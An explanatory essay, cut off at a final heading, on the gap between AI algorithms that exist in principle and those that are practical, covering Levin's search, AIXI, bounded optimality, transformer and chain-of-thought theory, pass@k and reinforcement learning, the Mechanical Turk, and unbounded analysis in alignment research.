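In phase 20, a 5-bit program runs for 32,768 steps and a 15-bit program runs for 32. Over the whole search, each program p gets about 2^(−length of p) of the total time. These shares add up to at most 1 because the programs are encoded so that none is the beginning of another.

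If some program p can solve the problem, Levin's search will also solve it, in at most about 2^(length of p) times the time it takes to run p and check its answer. The table shows the slowdown when p alone would take a microsecond.

| Length of p | Slowdown | Time for Levin's search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 10⁹ | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

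A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are much longer.

The slowdown depends on the length of p but not on the size of the problem, so theorists count Levin's search as optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose there is an undiscovered polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers. Levin's search would spend a fixed share of its time running that method, so it would also factor numbers in polynomial time. People would have had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, written out in full, since 1973, and still be unable to factor a 400-digit number with it. Requiring a concrete algorithm that runs in polynomial time is therefore still too weak a requirement.

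Hutter designed another algorithm that replaces Levin's factor with a factor of five. It starts from any correct but slow program, or from a precise statement of the problem. It spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for one that shows that another program gives the same results within a certain time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input. In the remaining time, it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed can be proved, provided that program's time limit is quick to calculate. This holds even if nobody has ever thought of that program.

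However, the algorithm has a fixed delay that doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, Hutter's formula gives more than 10³⁰⁸ steps, even with its unspecified constant set to one. Because the delay is the same for every input, theorists leave it out when they describe how running time grows. Hutter warns that the usual notation can be "severely misleading" because it ignores constants even as large as 10⁴².

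These slowdowns come from not knowing which programs are likely to work. *The New AI* describes a more general form of Levin's search that gives each program a share of time equal to its estimated probability of success, and can adjust these estimates as it solves more problems. If the right program has a probability of one in a thousand, the search is slower by a factor of about a thousand, however long the program is. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin's search successfully when they used it carefully. But the theorem that guarantees success does not provide good estimates, so they have to come from another source.

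### AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. Nobody has defined these last two tasks exactly, so the existence argument fails at its first step. As a remedy, Hutter proposes AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which researchers use mainly as a theoretical tool.

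AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a fixed number of future cycles. If it knew the rules of its environment, it could compare every possible way of behaving, much as minimax does in chess. It does not know them, so it considers every program q that could be producing its environment and that agrees with everything it has observed so far. The value of a policy p, meaning a complete plan for how to act in response to whatever happens, is

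V(p) = sum over all such q of 2^(−length of q) × R(p, q),

where R(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect if q were the true environment. AIXI takes the action that the policy with the highest value recommends. Short programs count for more, so an explanation of 10 bits has eight times the weight of one of 13 bits. As observations accumulate, they rule out more of the wrong explanations.

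AIXI defines exactly what an agent should do, but it is not an algorithm, because it is not computable. No computer can run it, even with unlimited time. Computing its sum over programs would require knowing which programs will eventually produce an observation and which will run forever without producing it, and the halting problem makes that impossible in general. A computer can only get closer and closer to the right values.

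Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, is an algorithm. It considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them at most t steps per cycle. Every program must propose an action and estimate the future reward that it expects to collect. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Go through every string of a chosen length and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward.
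2. Discard any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs for up to t steps.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

AIXItl requires a proof that a program does not overestimate its reward, because otherwise a bad program could be selected every time by outputting an enormous estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the same limits that has such a proof, if programs are compared by their estimated rewards. The guarantee does not cover programs that act well but lack this proof.

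Each cycle takes about 2ˡ × t steps. If l is 100 bits and t is one second of computing, a single action would take 4 × 10²² years, or 40 billion years if a trillion computers shared the work. If l is 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), 2ˡ is about 10²⁴⁰⁸. The initial proof search would usually take even longer than the cycles that follow. Hutter calls the factor 2ˡ "unreasonably large" and expects a direct implementation to work for toy problems at best.

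AIXItl is a short program, and its length grows only with the logarithm of its limits on program size and computing time. It therefore meets the demand for a concrete algorithm for general intelligence. If some program within those limits can match a person and justify its estimates, AIXItl can match that person too, given enough time. Hutter accepts that this seems to move the problem of AI to a different level without solving it in practice, but he argues that turning a vague problem into a question about computation is still progress. That is a fair claim for the definition, but it does not bring a usable machine any closer unless someone also cuts the computation required.

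### Right answers that come too late

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian call such algorithms calculatively rational, meaning that they eventually produce the choice that would have been right when they started computing. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Such a program would run out of time and lose every tournament game. According to *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), calculative rationality accounts for computability "but not for complexity".

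Russell and Subramanian treat the time of an action as part of the action. They call a pattern of behaviour feasible on a given machine if some program makes that machine produce each action when it is due. A program that produces the same actions later shows only that the behaviour is computable. Exhaustive chess search is like Nash's proof in this respect. Both guarantee that a winning or drawing strategy exists, but a player cannot use either to choose a move in the time available. For claims about what machines can achieve, resource limits matter more than whether someone has written down the algorithm.

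They propose bounded optimality as a better standard. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program running on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Suppose an agent must answer before a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. It can use one of three rules from their paper, and it scores nothing if the deadline arrives before the rule finishes.

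| Time needed | Quality of the answer | Chance of finishing in time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |

An agent that chose a rule only by the quality of its final answer would use the slowest one, but the five-second rule scores better. Russell and Subramanian applied the same reasoning to a simulated mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. At the best operating speed, a well-chosen sequence of neural networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network, without extra computing power.

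They also define a looser standard for cases where exact optimality is too hard to achieve. A program meets this standard if it would match any rival when run on a machine faster by some fixed factor. They say this is satisfactory unless the factor is enormous. Without that exception, Levin's search could count as a success even if it needed a machine 10³⁰ times faster.

However, setting a resource limit does not by itself produce a program. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory that plays chess under tournament rules. The memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best average result, and by definition it runs on the machine within the time limit. Like one of the three one-line programs, it exists and is easy to run, but nobody, including Russell and Subramanian, can identify it.

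The limit therefore has to cover finding the program as well as running it. Russell and Subramanian met this condition for agents built from simple rules. They showed that if the rules come from a suitably restricted language, a learning procedure can find an agent that is very likely to be almost as good as the best one. The number of training examples it needs grows only polynomially with the complexity of the rules. They had no such guarantee for chess, where the space of possible programs is far larger.

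## What neural networks can represent, learn and reach by repeated attempts

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. Someone who says that a network can do a task may mean that suitable weights exist, that training would find them, or that the trained network would succeed at least once in a large number of attempts. Theorems and experiments support claims of all three kinds, but people often cite them as evidence for stronger claims.

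### Weights that exist

A network consists of simple units. A basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant b, and switches on if the total is above zero. One unit on its own cannot even tell whether two inputs differ, as Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) explain in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*. The result comes from a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. If each input is 0 or 1, the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

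- b < 0, so that the unit stays off when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + b > 0, so that it switches on when only the first input is 1
- w₂ + b > 0, so that it switches on when only the second input is 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, so that it stays off when both inputs are 1

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is also positive, which contradicts the last condition.

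Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output (a hidden layer) solves the problem. One hidden unit switches on if at least one input is 1, and another switches on only if both are. The output unit switches on if the first is on and the second is off, which happens when exactly one input is 1.

The universal approximation theorem extends this to every continuous function. George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik proved versions of it in 1989. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region K, and let ε be a margin of error, as small as anyone likes. Then some number N of hidden units, with suitable weights, gives

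|f(x) − (v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_N σ(w_N·x + b_N))| < ε for every x in K.

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that replaces the abrupt switch, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant of hidden unit i, and vᵢ is the weight on that unit's output.

This is easiest to see with one input. If f is defined between 0 and 1 and its slope is never steeper than 1, we can divide that range into 100 equal intervals and place a unit at each boundary that switches on there and adds the change in f since the last boundary. The result is a staircase that stays within 0.01 of f. With ten inputs, the same method has to cover 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, small cells, and with the 784 pixels of a small black-and-white image, 10¹⁵⁶⁸. A network used this way is a lookup table like Block's conversation machine, and the theorem puts no useful limit on its size.

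Functions that a practical program can compute need far fewer units. A chip runs such a program with simple logic gates, and a few units can reproduce each gate. A network with many layers can therefore compute the function with about as many units as the chip uses gates. So for tasks that some fast algorithm can do, network size is not the main obstacle, but someone still has to find the weights, and the theorem gives no method for that.

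It also covers only the region K and assumes that f is already fixed, so it does not show that a network will give good answers to inputs unlike its training examples. Extrapolating from examples is itself a function, so some network approximates that too, as defenders of neural networks sometimes reply. But this reply does not address how to find that network.

### Transformers and intermediate steps

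Current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next one. A transformer passes the text through layers that each perform many operations in parallel. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of operations the transformer can perform one after another before predicting the next token is also fixed.

This is a handicap in tasks where each step depends on the last. Quanta Magazine (2024) gives the example of adding two large numbers, which language models often got wrong. In 2022, Google researchers found that models could solve many more problems if they wrote out the solution step by step, a technique known as chain of thought.

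Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, explain the improvement in terms of circuits. They assume that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores each number with a fixed number of bits. Without intermediate steps, such a transformer can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with simple logic gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that this class excludes parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Intermediate steps make parity easy. For 1011, the transformer can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each word depends only on the previous word and one new digit.

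More generally, they proved that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the tokens record the outputs of the gates one after another. In their experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, especially for transformers with few layers.

The number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length (about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens) adds little to what a transformer can solve. Unless some widely believed conjectures are false, such a transformer still cannot decide in general whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. It can solve more problems if the number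 of steps is proportional to the input length itself.

With no limit on the number of steps, transformers are Turing complete, so a suitable transformer can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic published a proof in 2021. In a common form of the argument, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, then looks back for the last symbol written there.

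No real transformer is Turing complete, because it can read only a limited amount of text at a time. A laptop is not Turing complete either, because its memory is limited, but a transformer using ordinary chain of thought also has to keep every intermediate token. According to *PENCIL* (2025), the text it must hold therefore grows in proportion to the running time of the computation. The paper's method alternates between writing tokens and removing those no longer needed, so the maximum length of the text depends on how much memory the computation uses. For a calculation with a million steps that needs only a thousand memory cells, this reduces the longest text from about a million tokens to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

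Proofs that transformers cannot do something are limited too. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) points out that these proofs concern inputs of any length, so a transformer that must fail on long inputs may still solve every input up to some bounded length. For the same reason, the theorem on n by n chess does not settle whether chess on the ordinary board is hard.

### The claim that transformers can solve any problem

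A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, candiddevmike, quoted a bolder summary of the result on circuits, according to which there is a mathematical proof that "transformers can solve any problem" as long as they can write as many intermediate tokens as they need. The commenter objected that the same could be said of humans who can think for as many generations as they need.

Taken literally, the summary is false, because no transformer can solve the halting problem. It is true for inputs of a fixed length, but for an uninteresting reason. A circuit can store the whole table of answers, so every yes-or-no question about n bits has a circuit of roughly 2ⁿ/n gates. For n = 100 this is about 10²⁸ gates, and a transformer writing one token per gate at a thousand tokens a second would take 4 × 10¹⁷ years. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length and does not show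 how to find any of them.

Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's authors, includes the limit when he presents the result in *LLM Reasoning*, a lecture at Stanford. Zhou (2025) says that a constant-size transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of size T can solve, provided the transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to T. He uses this to explain why models should write out their reasoning, since a model that answers directly might need an enormous number of layers. The theorem is useful for that purpose because it shows that intermediate steps remove a real limitation.

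In the discussion under candiddevmike's comment, wizzwizz4 accepted that transformers can represent any algorithm if they are large enough and run for long enough, but argued that this gives them no special ability to find algorithms, which is the hard part. The theorem doesn't refute that objection, because it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

### Whether training finds the weights

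For a single unit, a simple procedure finds suitable weights whenever they exist. It starts with all weights at zero. Each time the unit gets an example wrong, the procedure adds the input to the weights or subtracts it, depending on which answer was right. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give a proof, first published in 1962, that the unit makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes before it gets every example right. R is the length of the longest input, and γ (the margin) measures how much room the best dividing line leaves between the two groups of examples. If R is 1, the limit is 100 mistakes when γ is 0.1 and a million when γ is 0.001.

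There is no such guarantee for even slightly larger networks. In a 1992 paper, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered networks with two hidden units and one output unit, the arrangement that solves the two-input problem above, but with any number of inputs. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify every example in a given labelled set correctly.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Here, checking a set of weights takes one pass through the examples. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. Most theorists believe that none of them has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

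The result concerns the worst case. The proof uses training sets that encode another hard problem, and a training set of photographs or sentences may be much easier to fit. The proof also assumes that the network has exactly two hidden units. Blum and Rivest described a case where one network is hard to train but a more powerful one is easier.

A network can be made to fit its training examples without any search. Suppose the inputs are strings of zeros and ones. A unit with weight +1 wherever a certain string has a one, and −1 wherever it has a zero, reaches its highest total only on that string, so with the right constant it switches on for that string alone. A network with one such unit for each positive example fits any training set in which no string is labeled both "yes" and "no". But this network is another lookup table, and it outputs "no" for every string that was not in the training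 set.

Practical networks are large enough to make fitting easier, yet they often do well on new inputs. Blum and Rivest's hardness theorem is consistent with this but doesn't imply it. A claimed proof that learning human cognition is intractable also raises the question of which cases it covers. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar conclude from Blum and Rivest's theorem only that the existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect a reliable method of finding them with realistic resources. They distinguish between what a network can represent, what anyone can learn from a limited number of examples, and what training can achieve in a reasonable time.

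### Parity, which is easy to compute but hard to learn

A harder version of the parity task shows how much a network's ability to represent a function can differ from its ability to learn it. Someone secretly chooses 50 positions in a string of 100 bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled by whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, and has to predict the labels of new strings.

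A small network can represent the answer, and slightly more than 100 labelled strings are almost always enough to identify it. Each string gives one equation about which positions are in the secret set, and a computer can solve these equations in a fraction of a second with the elimination method that students learn for ordinary simultaneous equations.

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. This works badly here because there are about 10²⁹ possible sets of 50 positions, and the error hardly changes as a guess gets closer to the right one. Even a guess that has 49 of the positions right but leaves out the last one predicts the labels no better than a coin toss. Theorists have proved that when the secret set grows in proportion to the length of the string, a broad class of gradient-based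 methods needs a number of examples or steps that grows exponentially with that length.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes parity as hard for transformers to represent in a form that they can learn and that works on new inputs. Chain of thought helps by breaking the task into local steps, and the paper gives lower bounds on how many steps various problems need as the input grows.

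Worked examples also make learning much easier. If each training example shows the running parity of the secret positions, a small transformer can learn the task in a single update. The number of examples it needs grows only as the square of the string's length, so a 100-bit string requires 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Rivest and Robert Sloan published an early result of this type in 1988, for circuits that a learner studies one step at a time.

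But whoever writes the worked examples has to know the secret positions. The training data then contains the algorithm, so the network's success does not show that it could have found the algorithm by itself. Similarly, language models learn from textbooks and solved exercises that show the steps for problems people already know how to solve. For other problems, a model has to produce the steps itself, and a common method is to let it try many times and reward the attempts that succeed.

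### Success in at least one of many attempts

Researchers measure what a model can reach by repeated attempts with a score called pass@k. They let the model try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

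| Success rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | more than 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

If a model's chance p of succeeding on each attempt is above zero, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, approaches 100 per cent as k grows, however incompetent the model is. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a success rate of 0.25. With 16 independent guesses, their score is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99 per cent.

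Random guessing can also succeed on questions with longer answers, given enough attempts. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test language models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A random guess is right once in a thousand tries, so its pass@1,000, the chance of at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts, is 63 per cent. With unlimited attempts, a program that picks tokens at random will write a correct proof of any provable theorem. But if it picks from 100,000 possible tokens, it would need about 10⁵⁰⁰ attempts for a good chance of writing one particular 100-token proof.

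Improving each attempt usually helps more than adding attempts. Zhou gives the example of a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 2025, using each number from 1 to 10 once with only addition and multiplication. The numbers and operations can be combined in up to nine trillion ways, if equivalent expressions count separately. A version of Google's Gemini that writes out its reasoning started from 45 × 45 = 2025 and searched for two groups of numbers that each make 45. Its answer, (10 × 4 + 5) × (9 × 3 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1), equals 2025 but breaks the rules by leaving out the 6. The approach was still good, because a small change gives a correct solution: (10 × 4 + 5) × (6 × 3 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 2 + 1).

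### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Many researchers expected models trained with this method to discover new ways of reasoning, as game-playing programs had discovered new strategies.

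Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities by comparing models before and after this training. They used several sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and one Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and also tested programming and reasoning about images. They argued that if training had added abilities, the trained models should solve more problems than the original (base) models even when both could try each problem many times.

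The trained models did better with one attempt, but within tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set of problems. With 128 attempts each, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in Minerva, a mathematics set, than its trained version did. In another experiment, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while the score with 256 attempts fell steadily.

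The two scores can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 5 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B.

| | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

A model can reach a correct answer in mathematics by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest problems they had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model had solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts were correct. For 24 of them, at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout, and the figure for the trained model was 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the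 trained model to four of six. Luck therefore does not explain the main finding, although these samples are small. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, it was about as likely to write them as its own more typical solutions. They concluded that training had made existing lines of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model that was again given steps from outside, in this case a stronger model's written solutions, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

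Other researchers dispute that this is a general limit. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that training a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and on more varied tasks, enabled it to solve some problems that it had failed in every attempt before the training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues the opposite of Yue and colleagues for training that follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones.

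The order of training problems probably matters, because a model learns almost nothing from problems it almost never solves. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve a 20-step problem about once in a million attempts. In their main comparison of training methods, Yue and colleagues let their models try each problem eight times per round. With eight attempts, the model would have less than one chance in 100,000 of earning any reward in a round. For a five-step problem of the same kind, the chance would be 22 per cent. If practice on short problems made each step 90 per cent reliable, the model would solve the 20-step problem in 12 per cent of attempts.

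In that example, training only makes existing steps more likely, but it turns a problem the model would almost never solve into one it solves about once in eight attempts. This would count as a new ability in a test with 256 attempts, but not in one with ten million. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues chose limits that are practical to run, so their result is informative about the training methods they tested. They leave open whether models trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base models, and suggest improving the training through better exploration and longer interaction with an environment.

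### Picking out the right attempt

Even when pass@k is high, a user may not be able to tell which attempt is correct. The researchers who calculate the score can recognise a correct attempt because they already know the answers. A user with 1,000 attempts at a problem, only one of them correct, has to find it. Picking an attempt at random succeeds with probability p, the same as if the model had tried only once. Repeated attempts help only if the user has an evaluator (a program that automatically scores or checks proposed solutions) or some other way to choose.

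One substitute is to take the most common answer, which Zhou and his co-workers call self-consistency. He illustrates it with a word problem about a woman who sells eggs, where two sampled solutions give the correct total of $18 and one gives $26. The method works when the right answer is the most frequent one. If a model gives the right answer in 40 per cent of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50 per cent, more attempts make the wrong answer more certain to win. An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts has no chance of being chosen.

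An evaluator that makes mistakes is also of limited use when success is rare. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is correct, and that the evaluator accepts every correct solution but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about 10 wrong solutions and one correct one. For an accepted solution to be more likely right than wrong, the evaluator would have to accept fewer than one in a thousand of the wrong solutions, and this limit becomes stricter as success becomes rarer.

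Training also needs an evaluator, because the reward depends on it. Zhou said that a reliable verifier matters more in reinforcement learning than the choice of training algorithm. He said the method's main drawback is that "not all tasks are automatically verifiable". Tests can check much of what a program does, and proof-checking software can check a formal proof, but no software can reliably assess whether a research plan is good.

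In other fields a test exists but is slow. candiddevmike asked for stable fusion or a room-temperature superconductor as evidence of what language models can do. If a laboratory could make and measure one candidate material a week, 1,000 attempts would take 19 years. A simulation would be much faster, but it would identify the right material only if it were accurate for materials nobody has made yet.

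## What a solution that needs unlimited computing power can teach

Some AI researchers think it is worth writing down programs that nobody can run, such as exhaustive chess search or AIXItl, because doing so tests whether people understand what a task requires. Their standard example of someone who would have failed this test is Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess.

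### Poe's argument against a chess machine

Poe was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a large box and played chess. Wolfgang von Kempelen built it in 1769, and by the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting it in the United States, where it usually won. Before each game, Maelzel opened the doors of the box to show the machinery inside. In an essay in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe concluded that a man hid inside and changed position as the doors opened and closed.

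Poe was right about the hidden player, and some of his evidence was good. Something always stirred under the cloth on the Turk's left shoulder about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back a move at that moment, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had not yet copied the change onto the Turk's board. He inferred that someone inside was watching the opponent's board.

But he also claimed to have a mathematical proof that needed no observations:

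1. In a calculation, the data determine the second step, the second step determines the third, and so on until the answer.
2. It is therefore easy to conceive of a mechanism that goes through these steps, such as Charles Babbage's calculating machine.
3. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before it, and different spectators would recommend different moves.
4. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed in advance, the opponent's free choices would disrupt them.
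5. A chess machine would therefore have nothing in common with a calculating machine, and a mind must be choosing the Turk's moves.

The third step is true of the rules of chess, which usually allow several moves, but a machine can have a further rule for choosing among them. In Shannon's trivial example, the machine numbers the legal moves in some standard order and plays the first. It would play terribly, but its move would follow from the position as strictly as any step in a sum. The fourth step fails for the same reason. A machine with a rule for every position doesn't need to predict its opponent's moves, because each one gives it new data.

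The problem of playing well remains. Poe thought good play depended on the players' judgement, because he could not conceive of a procedure that would do the same job. He then inferred that no such procedure was possible, and the proof contains no other evidence for that conclusion.

Poe was at least right that chess needed something Babbage's machine lacked. According to the reference site History of Information, he was in effect saying that an automatic Turk would have to use the result of one operation to choose the next. Babbage later included this feature in his design for the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer he never finished.

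Another of Poe's arguments in the Southern Literary Messenger was based on the Turk's occasional losses. He reasoned that if someone discovered how to make a machine win one game, extending the same principle would make it win every game. Exhaustive search does apply the same principle in every position, although perfect play may only guarantee a draw. Poe's mistake here was to ignore how much computation that takes.

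### The search tree

Babbage already had the idea that Poe lacked. In a manuscript from 1821–22, he wrote out the nine moves of tic-tac-toe and defined each in relation to all the other possible moves, according to *Games Built the Computer* by the games scholar Samuel Pizelo. Pizelo regards this as an independent discovery of the search tree, though Babbage did not go on to find the best strategy. The manuscript remained unpublished, so Poe probably did not know about it.

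In his memoirs, Babbage recalls asking people of all ages and classes whether games of skill required human reason (*The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*, 1864). Almost all said yes, and some argued that otherwise an automaton could play them. A few who knew some mathematics accepted that a machine might be able to play them, but said nobody could build one because even simple games had "myriads of combinations".

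Babbage answered with a procedure. The machine first checks whether it can win at once, then whether its opponent is threatening to. If neither is the case, it looks for a move that would give it two ways to win, and if it finds none, it looks three or more moves ahead. This answers the fourth step of Poe's proof because the procedure applies to any position, so the machine faces the same kind of problem whatever its opponent does.

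The Spectator, reviewing the book in July 1864, reported Babbage's claim that automatons could play all games of skill "in principle at least". Babbage went further. He assumed that the longest chess game had 100 moves on each side, and found that the Analytical Engine could represent far more combinations than chess required. With 30 possible moves at each turn, there would be about 10²⁹⁵ lines of play. A row of 300 wheels, each showing one digit, has 10³⁰⁰ settings, so a machine could easily have more settings than chess has lines. But it would not have time to examine all those lines one after another, and Babbage had answered the objection about combinations as if it concerned memory.

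Shannon gave each chess position P an exact value f(P), which is +1 if White can force a win, 0 if the position is a draw and −1 if Black can force a win. A machine playing White could play perfectly by calculating f for the position after each legal move and choosing a move with the highest value. Exhaustive search calculates f exactly but far too slowly, so his practical program used a quick estimate of f, a quantity the search tree had defined precisely.

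### The case for unbounded analysis

The writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have turned this way of working into a method for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In this method, which they call unbounded analysis, researchers first look for a program that would solve the problem on a computer with unlimited power, and only later look for a practical one.

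Arbital argues that people who cannot state even a solution that assumes unlimited computing power are confused about what kind of work the problem requires, as Poe would have been if he had tried to write a chess program without the idea of search trees. The argument relies on the fact that any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.

The method separates ignorance of what to compute from ignorance of how to compute it cheaply:

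| Person and task | Knew what to compute? | Knew how to do it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Poe, chess (1836) | no | no |
| Shannon, perfect chess (1950) | yes | no |
| Shannon, perfect Nim (1950) | yes | yes |

Pruning and faster hardware bring a program like Shannon's closer to perfect play. A computer a trillion times faster would not have helped Poe, because he had no program to run on it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues think alignment researchers are in Poe's position, since nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI even on an unlimited computer.

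People can be in this position without realising it. In Yudkowsky's example, a philosopher analyses chess in terms of the "ideal goodness" of each move and represents it with a symbol, which makes the paper look formal. A programmer trying to build a chess machine from the paper writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, with random numbers as placeholders for each move's goodness. When only the "move-goodness" module is left, the programmer discovers that the philosopher never explained how to calculate a move's goodness.

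Shannon's f has the same role as "move-goodness", but Shannon explained how to calculate it. The programmer could have found the gap on the first day by trying to outline the whole program on a whiteboard. The word "intelligence" can hide the same kind of gap, as *The Futility of Intelligence* pointed out.

### Two ways the method can fail

Yudkowsky and his colleagues warn that a solution that needs unlimited computing power may leave out the hard part of the problem. One of their research problems is how an AI could build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the AI could simulate a proposed successor exactly, observe everything it would do, and then approve or reject it. This solves the problem completely, but we learn nothing from it, because the AI has to be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly, and the interesting case is a successor at least as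 capable as the AI that builds it.

They recommend turning whatever the solution left out into a new requirement. In this case, the AI has to judge its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. One version meets this requirement by having the AI search for mathematical proofs about the effects of its successor's behaviour. That search would also need an unrealistic amount of computing power, but even assuming that much power, researchers could not find a fully satisfactory design. Yudkowsky and his colleagues took this as a sign that they had kept at least part of the real difficulty. They worked on the problem for about nine years, only on paper.

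A researcher can also hide the hard part of a problem in an undefined term. Hutter's definition of AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can alter or damage the agent. A real robot could drop an anvil on its own head, and nobody has an unbounded solution that allows for this. A researcher might try to fix the formula by adding a term for the expected value of everything that changes or destroys the agent. The formula would look complete, but nobody could calculate the new term, just as nobody could calculate "move-goodness".

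Trying to write the program shows when a term is undefined, but not when the solution leaves out the hard part. The exact simulation and Levin's search both leave it out, yet both are valid programs. Someone can therefore state an unbounded solution and still understand little about the problem.

Exhaustive chess search was useful because part of it still worked when Shannon limited it to looking a few moves ahead. Later programmers could also improve it, as they did with alpha-beta pruning. The exact simulation isn't useful in this way, because an AI that could run only the first tenth of it would learn nothing about what its successor would do afterwards. Researchers can't always tell in advance whether a solution will be useful in this way. They also can't test a program that needs unlimited computing power by running it, so they may not notice its mistakes.

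### The objection that intelligence comes from limits

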